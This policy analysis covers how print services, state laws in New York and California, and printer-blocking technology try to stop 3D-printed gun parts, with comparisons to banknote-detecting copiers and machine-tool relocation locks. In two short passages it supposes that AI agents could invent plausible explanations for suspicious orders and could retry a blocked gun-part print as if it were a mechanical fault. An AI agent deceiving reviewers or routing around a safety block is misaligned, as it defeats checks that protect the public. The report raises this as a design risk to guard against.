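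A business that orders from Xometry Europe for delivery outside the European Union must give the product's intended use and customs tariff number within two days of accepting the quote. Xometry could use this information to screen for weapon orders as well as to prepare shipments. Screening would work better if Xometry asked every customer about intended use before giving a quote, though that would slow down a service whose main attraction is speed.

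### From upload to refusal

Most of these companies start by requiring a declaration from the customer. Shapeways' *Terms and Conditions* (2023) required customers to certify that their files broke no federal law, including firearms law, and to declare any file that was subject to ITAR or to the stricter parts of the EAR. Shapeways relied on these declarations and held customers liable for its losses if a declaration was wrong.

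The company then has to pick out the orders that need a closer look. Under the 2021 policy, Shapeways was likely to flag gun replicas longer than 10 cm for additional review. Software can easily measure length, but it would have more difficulty recognising that an object was a gun, a problem that recent state laws on printers also raise. Users could also report models they saw in Shapeways' online shops. Private orders don't get this scrutiny because nobody outside the company sees them.

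Next, a person may examine the order. After the customer accepts a quote, Xometry Europe allows three working days for a technical examination. Xometry UK may also reject a customer with an unsatisfactory credit reference. These reviews protect the company from jobs it can't do and from unpaid bills. A reviewer who is already looking at the design could check for weapon parts with little extra work, but would need training to recognise them and enough time to ask questions.

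A customer may be able to resolve doubts about a design. Shapeways invited designers to email its Trust and Safety team before finishing a model, even if they had only an idea. Designers who broke its obscenity rules could also defend a model on artistic grounds, but the weapons rules offered no similar defense. That difference is reasonable for a part that clearly belongs in a gun, since an explanation won't change what the part does, but it is less fair to someone whose part merely looks suspicious.

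AI agents make these conversations less informative, because an agent that handles a customer's email could produce a plausible explanation in seconds, whether or not it was true. Xometry's request for an email from a responsible person at the customer's company is a useful model, because it identifies somebody who can be held responsible for the answer. A service could ask the same of any customer whose agent places an order, and phone that person to confirm the answer when it has doubts about a part.

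If the company refuses the order, what happens to the customer's money depends partly on when the company found the problem.

| Company | Before production | Once production has started |
|---|---|---|
| FacFox | Refunds the order and sends a warning | Destroys parts found at dispatch, without a refund, and may claim any courier's fine from the customer |
| Shapeways (2023 terms) | Refuses to print and issues a refund | Keeps the finished part and may withhold some of the refund |
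| Xometry Europe | No contract, unless the customer raised the matter separately | Stops work, delivers nothing and seeks to recover its costs |
| Xometry UK | No contract, unless agreed in writing | Stops work and ends the contract, with no liability for the customer's losses |

FacFox's check at dispatch is worth copying because it gives staff another chance to spot a weapon part, this time as a finished object. Materialise also reserves the right to stop an order already under way.

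The financial penalties are probably too small to stop a determined customer, who loses nothing if the company finds the part early. They may do more harm to an honest hobbyist who misunderstood the rules and has to pay for a part the company destroys. Closing the account is a stronger response. FacFox permanently suspends customers who repeatedly upload weapon components and blocks them from opening new accounts, and Shapeways reserved the right to end anyone's service without notice. A shared warning system, like the one the US government has proposed for DNA companies, would make it harder for banned customers to move to a competitor, but customers should be able to challenge mistaken entries.

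### What one part can't reveal

Even a careful reviewer will miss some weapon parts. Midlands 3D, a British print service, bans anything it believes to be related to firearms. But *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms* acknowledges that it is "increasingly difficult" to avoid printing weapon components unintentionally, and that modern printing materials can turn even decorative and costume items into functional weapons. A reviewer therefore has to consider the material as well as the shape, since a prop that is harmless in one plastic could be dangerous in a stronger one.

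A reviewer who sees a single part can measure it, estimate its strength and see how many the customer wants. The reviewer can't tell from the part what the rest of the assembly looks like, whether the customer already has the other components or holds a firearms licence, or who will end up with the finished object. The reviewer can ask, but can verify only some of the answers. For example, staff can look up a licence number, but it is much harder to check a claim that a part belongs to a camera mount.

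Gun parts are also likely to be a tiny share of orders, so even an accurate reviewer would flag mostly harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that 10 orders in 100,000 are for gun parts. A reviewer recognises 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless orders, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged orders would be for a gun part. If staff spent ten minutes on each flagged order, they would need about 168 hours to find the nine.

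Refusing every flagged order would save this time but turn away about 1,000 honest customers. A service could save some of the time more fairly by using what it knows about the customer. An order from a long-standing client that makes medical equipment might need only a quick look, while a new account with no business address would get a telephone call. DNA companies also check both the order and the customer.

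### Singapore's law on blueprints

Since 1 July 2025, it has been an offence in Singapore to possess gun blueprints without a licence. This could create legal trouble for a print service as soon as a customer uploads a gun file, even if the company refuses the order, because it then has a copy on its servers. In places without such a law, refusing the order is usually enough.

The law may also make refusals more useful. Someone who uploads a gun file to a Singaporean service has shown that they possess it, so a refused order could become evidence of an offence if the company reports it. Elsewhere, a refusal might only delay the same customer. Reporting refused orders would let print services help enforce a control on files, although they would learn only about customers who used a service instead of their own printer.

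Companies need to know what to do with a weapon file after refusing the order. Deleting it at once would limit their legal exposure but might destroy evidence that the police could use, while keeping it might look like unlicensed possession. New Jersey's possession law requires knowledge and intent, which should protect a shop that receives a file unexpectedly and refuses the job. Any government that bans possession of these files could give companies similar protection, a simple way to report an upload, and clear instructions on how long to keep the file.

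### Records and results

The companies' policies describe what they refuse, but not how often they catch it. Shapeways came closer than most to publishing results. Its *2018 Transparency Report* counts 638 intellectual property complaints that year, including 331 about trademarks and 291 about copyright, but doesn't count the weapon orders the company refused.

This difference probably reflects who complains. The intellectual-property complaints came from just 31 rights holders, who had a financial reason to search Shapeways' public shops for copies of their products. No rights holder looks for gun parts in private orders, so the company has to find them itself, and it gains little by publishing how many it found.

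The same report shows how a print service can help investigators afterwards. A US government agency asked how many times Shapeways had printed a particular model from its marketplace. Shapeways sent a link to its privacy policy and offered to discuss the request, but the agency didn't pursue it. Shapeways also complied with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in connection with a criminal prosecution. The report doesn't identify the crime, so the case may not have involved weapons. Still, a service that keeps a customer's account, design and delivery address has evidence that printing at home wouldn't create. This may deter some customers even if the service's review is poor.

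Those records can disappear. Shapeways went bankrupt in July 2024, and members of its Dutch management team and two of its founders bought the name and restarted the business. Shapeways' *What is the timeline of SW history* explains that the new owners received none of the old customer data, including accounts and orders. They also plan to delete customers' designs after a period without use. This protects customers' privacy, but staff can't compare a new order with a deleted design, and investigators can't obtain it. A service could delete the designs but keep a short record of each refusal, with the customer's name and the reason.

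Refusal counts leave out the gun parts that services failed to catch. Test orders could show how often that happens, as they did for the DNA companies. Several services also ban realistic replicas, so testers could safely order a solid plastic model that can't fire to see whether those services check their orders. Passing such a test would be a minimum standard, since a whole replica is much easier to recognise than one component of a working gun.

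## New York and California laws on printers that refuse gun parts

A print service's refusal doesn't stop someone who owns a printer. In May 2026, New York passed the first American law intended to make printers themselves block gun parts, and California passed another in September. Both laws depend on blocking technology, which checks each file and prevents printing if the file would produce a gun or certain gun parts. Neither state requires printers to have this technology yet, and the requirement may never take effect in either state.

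### The two laws compared

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May as part of a budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the definitions and timetable, and its *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the ban on sales. California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September, and CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text and earlier versions.

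| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and CNC machines | 3D printers only |
| Items to refuse | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, any "major component of a firearm", machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Ban | Selling or delivering a machine without blocking technology | Selling one, offering it for sale or transferring it for payment |
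| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, after written approval from the attorney general | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, plus any exceptions the state's Department of Justice adds |
| Enforcement | Court orders, restitution and private lawsuits, plus $5,000 per product for a "gun industry member" | No penalty in the text |
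| Start | One year after the state publishes its rules | One year after the state publishes its rules, which depend on an outside standard |

The two states' laws differ most in which machines they cover. New York's definition of a 3D printer includes any machine that cuts material away from an object by following a digital design file, so it covers CNC machines. California's definition covers only machines that build an object from fused layers of "a resin or similar material", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). A separate 2023 California law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023), restricts CNC mills, but only those whose sole or primary function is making guns.

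If a New York shop bought a new mill to cut the aluminium bracket, the mill would need blocking technology. Only businesses with both gun licences could get an exemption and buy an unrestricted machine. California, by contrast, exempts printers that make film props but not those of licensed gun manufacturers, although its Department of Justice could add an exemption for them.

Late amendments to AB 2047 removed an exemption for industrial printers, as the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo points out in *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). Fabbaloo concludes that the bill now applies to every 3D printer. That may be slightly too strong, because a company that sells machines that fuse metal powder could argue that metal isn't similar to resin.

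People in both states can keep the printers they already own. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, but neither law makes an exception for sales of used printers. Once California's ban starts, selling an old printer without blocking technology would be illegal, though giving it away would not. New York bans delivery as well as sale, so a gift might also break the law there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that New York's law exposes second-hand sellers to liability.

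New York's $5,000 penalty may not apply to an ordinary electronics shop, which might not count as a gun industry member. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the sales and make the shop return the money. California's final text makes the sale unlawful but specifies no consequences for the seller, though prosecutors might be able to use general laws against unlawful business practices.

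New York passed its printer rules in the same part of the budget as new crimes. These cover people who use printers to make ghost guns, according to the New York State Assembly's *A10005 Summary*. Barros Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the budget also makes it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences. New York has therefore restricted files, much as New Jersey did, as well as printers.

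Other states have put the duty on the person who uses the machine. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1144*, in force since 1 July 2026, makes it a crime to knowingly make a gun or certain components with a printer or CNC machine, with exceptions for federally licensed manufacturers and accredited gunsmithing courses. It places no requirements on companies that make or sell the machines. Washington considered both approaches. Its governor signed a law on making guns with these machines in March, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Bill actions* (2026). Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* (2026) reports that a separate bill on blocking technology stalled.

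### When the bans could start

New York officials have 90 days to convene a working group. The group then has a year to recommend standards, the state has nine months to turn them into rules, and the ban on sales starts a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts three years, so Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) puts the start of the ban at about 2029.

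The working group must include experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security and firearms regulation. It has to recommend minimum performance standards for the blocking technology and ways to make it harder to circumvent. The law sets no detection rate or limit on false alarms, so the group has to propose both. The group can also decide that the technology isn't feasible, in which case the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides otherwise.

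AB 2047 originally had a fixed timetable too. One version would have banned sales of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and required the state to publish a list of approved models. The August amendments removed the list, the dates and a $25,000 penalty. Under the final version, the Department of Justice must wait for ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes industrial standards.

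By 1 July 2027, the department must start checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own rules or guidance. The ban on sales begins a year later. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check.

Some summaries confuse these dates. *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a waiting period that ends on 1 July 2027, but that is the latest date for the checks to begin. After the 2029 date, the department no longer has a duty to keep looking, but the rest of the law remains in force, so a later attorney general might be able to resume the search.

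If the department finds a standard in July 2027 and takes the full 24 months, the ban will start in mid-2030. A standard that appears just before the 2029 cut-off could delay the ban until mid-2032. The department may borrow from other states' standards when it writes its rules, but only ASTM can start the process. New York could therefore have a working standard of its own while California was still waiting for ASTM.

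Stevenson thinks ASTM is unlikely to publish a standard. He speculates in Fabbaloo's August article that California's senators knew the idea wouldn't work and wanted somebody else to take the blame for dropping it. A more generous explanation is that they didn't want to require a technology before anyone had shown that it worked. Either way, the decision now depends heavily on ASTM, which California doesn't control.

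### How a printer could recognise a gun part

A printer could check either the design file or the machine file. New York's law allows for both. The June version of AB 2047 did as well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), but the final version uses the term "detection algorithm" without defining it.

The simplest method is to compare each file with a library of known gun files. New York may build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and outside experts under safeguards. According to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*, Washington's stalled bill would have required printers to use an official database of files that law enforcement had identified. The library needn't be enormous, because the Swiss researchers who searched the ordinary web found only around 1,000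 distinct designs.

A search for exact copies should raise few false alarms, but it will miss any design that isn't in the library. An early version of AB 2047 would have required detection software to recognise modified versions of commonly shared files as well as the files themselves, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

To recognise modified versions, the software has to compare shapes. It measures a part's dimensions and other features and refuses the job if they are similar enough to those of a known gun part. In *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026), Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops geometric search, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready to use on this problem. He has a commercial interest in that being true, and finding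 similar parts in a catalogue is easier than deciding which of them belong to guns. Somebody also has to set the similarity threshold, and a lower one catches more gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects, such as coat hooks.

Another method is to train a model on examples of guns and harmless objects and use it to classify new jobs. The model could recognise a design that resembles no single file in the library. *C3PO* (2018) proposes a system that either reads the machine file or films the print from above, and tries to identify a weapon at an early stage. With a camera, the system could assess the object itself, but only after printing had started.

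New York also includes CNC machines, such as mills, whose files are harder to screen for gun parts. Software can reconstruct a part's shape from a printer's machine file, but a mill's file describes only the cuts, so the software must also know the shape of the material before cutting. Results from tests on printers may therefore not apply to mills.

Earlier versions of AB 2047 described two places where the check could run. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, could examine every machine file before printing, or the printer could accept jobs only from one slicing program, which would examine the design before turning it into machine instructions. Either way, an AI agent's job would go through the same check as a person's. Kiln, which lets agents run a user's own printer and doesn't restrict the shapes they print, would have to work with whatever checks the printer imposed.

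Kiln's agents already retry failed prints, and they might treat a refusal to print a gun part as another fault to fix. Printers could reduce this risk by reporting refusals differently from mechanical failures, so the agent's software could stop and tell the user.

### Published tests

The published evidence on detection is limited. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) presents a set of images for recognising printed objects and reports 98.16% accuracy in a test of its own classifier for illegal weapons.

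An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, letting a gun part through and blocking something harmless, which matter for different reasons. It also depends on the mix of objects in the test. If only 1 print job in 10,000 were a gun part, software that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. To judge a detector, a regulator needs its detection rate and its false-alarm rate separately.

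*C3PO*, from the same year, offered a new image database because the lack of large ones was holding the field back. It described the development of robust recognition systems as "still an arduous journey".

Companies have since started to offer products. 3DPrinterOS, which runs a platform for managing printers, partnered with Montclair State University in New Jersey to develop a detection algorithm, and Print&Go launched a system called 3D GUN'T, according to *Daring AM*. Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggests that catching 90% of gun parts would probably be fairly good, but adds that the false-alarm rate matters too.

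New York's working group could settle much of this by running its own test. The test would need gun designs that the software's developers hadn't seen, a large sample of ordinary print jobs, and testers with no product to sell. The ordinary jobs are important because a detector that easily distinguishes a pistol from a toy elephant may still confuse plumbing parts with gun parts.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

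Like reviewers at print services, printers with blocking technology would probably raise mostly false alarms because gun parts are rare. In an invented example, these printers receive 1,000,000 jobs, of which 100 are gun parts. The detector catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so about 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

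Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are right far more than catching more gun parts does. If the detector caught all 100 gun parts, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. A detector that still caught 95 but flagged only 0.01% of harmless jobs would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms would be right. Even if that detector caught only 70 gun parts, about 41% of its alarms would be right.

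Existing classifiers may be a long way from that. If the 2018 classifier's 1.84% error rate applied to the harmless jobs in the example, it would block about 18,400 of them.

A print service can call a customer about a suspicious order, but a home printer has no staff to make that check. Neither law gives owners a way to challenge a wrong refusal, though the rules could add one. Most people might never see a false alarm, while someone who designs pipe fittings could get one every week. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a print farm that ran 1,000 harmless jobs a day would have about ten refused, perhaps many of them overnight when nobody was there to deal with them.

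Supporters could reasonably still favour the technology with about 105 false alarms for every true one, as in the original example, because a blocked coat hook wastes a little of somebody's time, whereas a gun can kill. But refusing the 95 jobs that set off true alarms would prevent fewer than 95 guns, because some of those people would get the part another way.

### Shapes with more than one use

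Critics' most basic objection is that a part's shape doesn't reveal its purpose, which also makes orders hard for print services to judge. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), Stevenson gives the example of a hand drill model that looks a little like a pistol, and concludes that reliable detection is impossible.

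Whether it is impossible for printers to block gun parts depends on how reliable the blocking has to be. Supporters can argue that a printer doesn't need to understand every shape if it recognises commonly shared designs. The early version of AB 2047 expressly barred the state from demanding a perfect success rate. Washington's *HB 2321* was far more demanding, requiring rejection "with a high degree of reliability" and protection against users with significant technical skill.

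The reply works better for parts such as a complete frame, which has many features to compare, than for a barrel, which is nearly a plain tube. New York's phrase "major component of a firearm" presumably includes barrels, so its working group may have to choose between missing them and blocking many pipes. Gun parts also lack the kind of identifying marks that banknotes can carry for copiers to detect.

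### Open firmware and small manufacturers

Many hobbyists change the software on their printers or build their own machines, and developers share much of that software freely. EFF argues that people who want to print guns illegally could build a printer. Blocking technology might then inconvenience other users without stopping the people it targets.

Laws can ban tampering with the blocking technology, but such bans can also affect hobbyists. Earlier versions of AB 2047 made it a crime to disable blocking technology in order to make guns. *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, an EFF post about one of those versions, objected that the bill would criminalise ordinary practices such as running alternative open-source programs. A later draft limited the offences to people who intended to make guns or help others make them unlawfully, which would have protected most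 hobbyists. The final law has no such offence, so hobbyists are safer, but California has one less way to discourage tampering.

Fabbaloo's article on New York argues that small manufacturers couldn't afford to develop their own detection systems, and that printers powerful enough to run the checks themselves would cost more. It predicts that some brands will leave the state. The article also suggests that one company could develop a checking service and sell access to the others. New York's shared library would save manufacturers some work as well. But a paid service could make every print slightly more expensive, and someone would have to keep it running for as long as people used the printers.

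Under both laws, a printer with blocking technology must not start any job until the software has cleared it. If the checks depended on a company that closed, printers with a strict design could no longer print anything. The rules could require manufacturers to plan for this, perhaps by having printers keep a copy of the library.

### Privacy and later uses

A check that runs on a remote server needs a copy of every design, or at least enough information to identify it. Mir warns that this would put people's artistic and commercial designs at risk. Businesses have particular reason to worry because their prototypes may be trade secrets. Fabbaloo asserts that California's system would require all printers to be online and to send their files to an outside service.

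Neither law requires a designer's files to leave the building, because both define blocking technology broadly enough to allow a check on the printer itself. The objection applies only to checks that send files elsewhere, although these may be the cheapest way to comply and therefore the one most manufacturers choose. Regulators could address the objection by requiring local checks wherever practical and banning companies from keeping files that pass.

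It is harder to guarantee that the technology will be used only for guns. Barros Farrar reports fears that governments could later make printers refuse to print protest symbols, or that companies could use the same system against repair parts and fan art. Supporters reply that there are no plans to extend it and that guns are a special case. Both statements may be true today, but they would not bind a future legislature. Extending the system would be technically easy, since much of the work would be adding files to a library. A legal limit on the library's contents would be more reassuring than a statement about current plans, and New York's law already restricts its library to guns and illegal gun parts.

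### Constitutional limits

Mir also argues that blocking software ends up stopping lawful speech. A sculpture wrongly flagged as a gun part is a fair example. The free-speech argument is weaker for real gun parts, because the printer laws only affect what a machine will make and don't stop anyone from publishing or discussing a design. The Third Circuit's distinction between communicating with a file and using it to do a job would help New York and California, although that court's rulings don't bind courts in either state.

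NRA-ILA objects on the basis of the right to bear arms. Its executive director, John Commerford, told Lieb that home gunmaking is an old American tradition and that the measures restrict only people who obey the law. But California already bans people without a state manufacturer's licence from printing guns, so a printer that blocks guns doesn't stop them from doing anything legal. Lieb cites Everytown figures showing that eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require them to have serial numbers. The constitutional question is therefore mostly whether those bans are valid.

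People who can legally make guns may have the stronger legal challenge to these laws. A manufacturer that couldn't buy a suitable printer for lawful work would have a clearer injury to show in court than a hobbyist who had never tried to print a gun. New York exempts some legal gunmakers, while California leaves it to its Department of Justice to decide whether to exempt licensed manufacturers.

Barros Farrar thinks New York is in a stronger legal position than a federal agency would be, because its legislature passed the requirement directly. That protects the law from the complaint that officials exceeded their powers, but not from a claim that the legislature violated the Constitution.

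### Whether deterring casual users is enough

Blocking technology doesn't have to stop everybody to meet its supporters' aims. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, has argued that rules on files and machines would add barriers for people who want to make illegal weapons, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Barros Farrar describes the law as a bet that the added difficulty will discourage most would-be gunmakers, and points out that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easiest option.

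David Tobin, who has led opposition to AB 2047, replies in the same article that the conduct is already illegal and that the state should enforce its existing laws. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. His association supports the legislation, but he told Lieb that it is "not going to work" and is mainly a political statement.

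Tobin overlooks how hard it is to enforce a ban on something people do at home. The police usually learn of a printed gun after somebody has made it, whereas a printer could block the print beforehand. Decker is probably right about determined criminals, but nobody has measured how many would-be gunmakers are determined. Nor has anyone measured how many people gave up on the Liberator when its best-known source went offline.

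Not all of the supporters' examples fit the argument that blocking technology deters casual users. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* mentions 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Someone who has made that many guns is no longer a casual user. Blocking technology might have stopped the first one, when the teenager perhaps knew much less, but by the twenty-seventh the teenager would have been fairly experienced.

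The number of older printers also limits the laws' effect. Decker estimates that there are over 3 million 3D printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. Printers already in people's homes would not need blocking technology, and a buyer in New York could travel to a state without such a law. The laws would have more effect if manufacturers changed every printer they sell, and Barros Farrar expects two states as large as New York and California to lead them to do so. If the states set very different standards, though, some manufacturers may find it easier to sell separate models or not sell in one of the states.

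Some prosecutors want printer makers to adopt blocking technology without waiting for the rules. In July 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to ask for this, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). A company that agreed could begin with a warning that the owner can dismiss, and publish how often the warning appeared and how often owners reported a mistake. This would provide a false-alarm rate from actual use before any printer had to refuse a job, and New York's working group could use it to decide whether the technology is feasible.

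## Copiers that refuse banknotes and machine tools that lock when moved

Some machines already restrict what their owners can do, as printers that refuse gun parts would. Many colour copiers won't reproduce banknotes, and some advanced machine tools stop working if anyone moves them without the manufacturer's consent. Both controls have been in use for about twenty years, long enough to provide some evidence of what controls built into machines can do.

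Supporters of printer blocking often cite the banknote example. In WHYY's *3D printing companies take action against 3D guns*, Chelsea Parsons, a gun policy expert at the Center for American Progress, called the effort to prevent counterfeiting a "really useful" analogy. Both problems began when cheap equipment let untrained people make something that had previously taken skill and money.

### How copiers came to recognise money

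In the 1990s, scanners and colour printers let people counterfeit banknotes without an engraver's skill or a printing press. According to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. Many of the new counterfeiters were amateurs, including "pranksters and students", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Advanced Counterfeit Deterrence*.

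In May 2000, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a technical response to counterfeiting. This work produced the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which stops computers and imaging devices from capturing or reproducing a protected note. When the governors announced it in March 2004, several leading hardware and software companies had already adopted it voluntarily, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). Because the central banks had developed the system, manufacturers didn't each have to invent a detector.

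Banknotes carry marks that make them easier to detect. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) explains that the newest $10, $20 and $50 notes had patterns and ink colours meant to prevent copying on colour copiers, along with a separate digital feature in the printed lines. A machine can look for these marks instead of judging whether a picture resembles money, which should keep false alarms rare. Older copiers shouldn't need an update to recognise a new note if it carries marks they already detect.

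Adobe had added the system to Photoshop by January 2004. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers already used it, and that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature. That August the European Central Bank called for EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers to include the system, Business Recorder (2004) reported. But the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* still describes adoption as voluntary. That document was written after the group had grown from 27 members to 32, and the group now has 36, according to its *About CBCDG*. The group refers only to "leading" manufacturers, so it is unclear how many machines lack the system.

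To limit the burden on honest users, the central banks also worked with manufacturers to make sure the detector didn't noticeably affect a product's performance. The system doesn't track what people do with their computers, and anyone with a legitimate use for a picture of a banknote can ask the central bank for one. New York's exemption for gunsmiths serves a similar purpose but is stricter, because they must hold two licences.

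### What happened to counterfeiting

Counterfeit notes have become rarer. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, estimates that roughly 1 note in 80,000 in the United States is counterfeit, and at most about 1 in 40,000. An official estimate using similar methods and data from 2005 was 1 in 10,000. The rate for euro notes fell from about 65 counterfeits per million in 2005, according to the National Research Council, to 14 per million in 2025, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026).

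It is hard to tell how much copiers and software contributed. Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, attributes the American decline in counterfeiting at least partly to more secure notes and better public education, and acknowledges that nobody can separate the causes with certainty. The euro has also had a new series of notes since 2013.

Detection hasn't stopped people from printing counterfeit money on ordinary equipment. Nearly 90% of American counterfeits of $20 or less are of low quality, and low-quality notes typically come from inkjet printers or copiers. This figure doesn't show how many of those machines had a detector.

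Older figures from the National Research Council are slightly more encouraging. In fiscal year 2005, notes from inkjet printers made up about 52% of the value of counterfeits passed in the United States. Notes made by electrophotography, the process used in laser printers and most colour copiers, made up only 4%. Many colour copiers could already detect banknotes by then, which may have kept that share low. But inkjet printers were also cheaper and far more common in homes, which could explain the whole difference.

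Canada's experience is a reason not to give detection too much credit. A Bank of Canada official was directing the central banks' project in 2004, but a year later Canada had about 1,000 counterfeits per million notes, roughly fifteen times the euro's rate. Older notes without the marks may have been part of the problem.

The National Research Council's committee sketched a model of how counterfeits move from production to removal. The model included notes that were never made because a machine blocked them, but the committee didn't know the values of many of the model's variables. Blocked notes are especially hard to count because they never reach a bank.

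Central banks describe detection as only one of several layers of protection. Someone who prints a poor copy still has to get a shopkeeper to accept it, and the Federal Reserve's sorting machines catch counterfeits that reach its banks. A printed gun part only has to work, and no cashier examines it afterwards, so blocking technology would have to provide more of the protection by itself.

### Machine tools that need the maker's permission to restart

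Export controls cover some machine tools because they can make parts for weapons programmes. High-end machining centres, a kind of CNC machine, can make components for the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008). The United States and Japan restrict exports of them, but a company that checks its first buyer carefully can still lose track of the machine when that buyer resells it. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* describes a hypothetical dealer who offers a legitimate factory 25% above the usual price for its machine on behalf of a client in a restricted country.

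A relocation lock is meant to prevent that resale. If a sensor detects that the machine has been moved, the machine won't restart until the manufacturer issues a new code. Citizen fitted these sensors from 2001 to machines it exported to Asian countries and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. Yamazaki Mazak, another large manufacturer, announced in December 2007 that it was installing them on every new machine, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). Mazak expected the locks to deter some buyers. Other manufacturers may have used similar devices without saying so.

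The lock extends export control beyond the original sale, since the maker can ask where the machine has gone before issuing a code. Its value depends on how well the maker verifies the answer. The lock doesn't restrict what the machine makes, so a machine shop can use a mill fitted with it to cut any part that a customer or an AI agent orders, as long as the mill stays where it is.

American Machinist described Citizen and Mazak as taking compliance "beyond the letter of the law", whereas Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* suggests that the US government required the locks. The companies had good reason to act voluntarily, because a scandal over a diverted machine could damage even a manufacturer that had broken no law.

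Locks that disable a machine when it is moved also burden honest owners. Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) describes a complaint on a machinists' forum from the owner of a Mori Seiki mill that shut down whenever he moved it. Getting the manufacturer's permission could take a month, which is a long time for a shop that only wants to rearrange its floor. This was one owner's complaint, and other manufacturers may respond much faster.

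People on the same forum said that manufacturers had introduced the locks because their machines were reaching Iran in breach of the embargo. Forum posts are weak evidence, but two Japanese export-control cases are better documented. In June 2007, Mitutoyo, a maker of precision measuring devices, was fined about $350,000 for breaking export controls and lost the right to export certain products for three years. Four of its former executives received prison sentences. In August 2008, Japanese authorities raided Horkos, a machine-tool maker, over accusations that it had understated the grade of its machines to avoid needing export licences.

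Neither case shows whether the locks work, because Mitutoyo's products were measuring devices and Horkos was accused of making false declarations itself. A lock offers little protection against a dishonest manufacturer, who issues the codes, but is more useful when an honest manufacturer has a dishonest customer. A smuggler whose machine won't start is unlikely to complain in public, so the locks may have prevented some illegal resales that nobody has heard about.

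### Four conditions for controlling a machine

Banknote detection and relocation locks work in different ways, but both have advantages that gun-part blocking mostly lacks.

| Condition | Banknote detection | Relocation locks | Gun-part blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target carry a deliberate mark? | Yes, central banks print it on the notes | It doesn't need one, because the sensor only detects movement | No |
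| How many manufacturers must cooperate? | A fairly small number of large companies | Every maker of restricted machines | Many, as well as people who build their own printers |
| Can owners replace the software? | Seldom easily | Probably not easily, since the maker controls the restart code | Often |
| Does the maker keep in contact with the machine? | It doesn't need to | Yes, after every move | Sometimes, but many printers work offline |

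The lack of a mark in gun files is the hardest problem to solve. Fabbaloo's *3D Printers* (2013) reports that people were already asking about the comparison with copiers when a California state senator proposed regulating 3D printers that year. Fabbaloo's later article, *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers*, gives the main objection, that currency has a fixed design while weapon components "can take many shapes". Licensed gun companies could add a digital mark to their own files, but someone designing guns for people who can't legally own them has no reason to do so.

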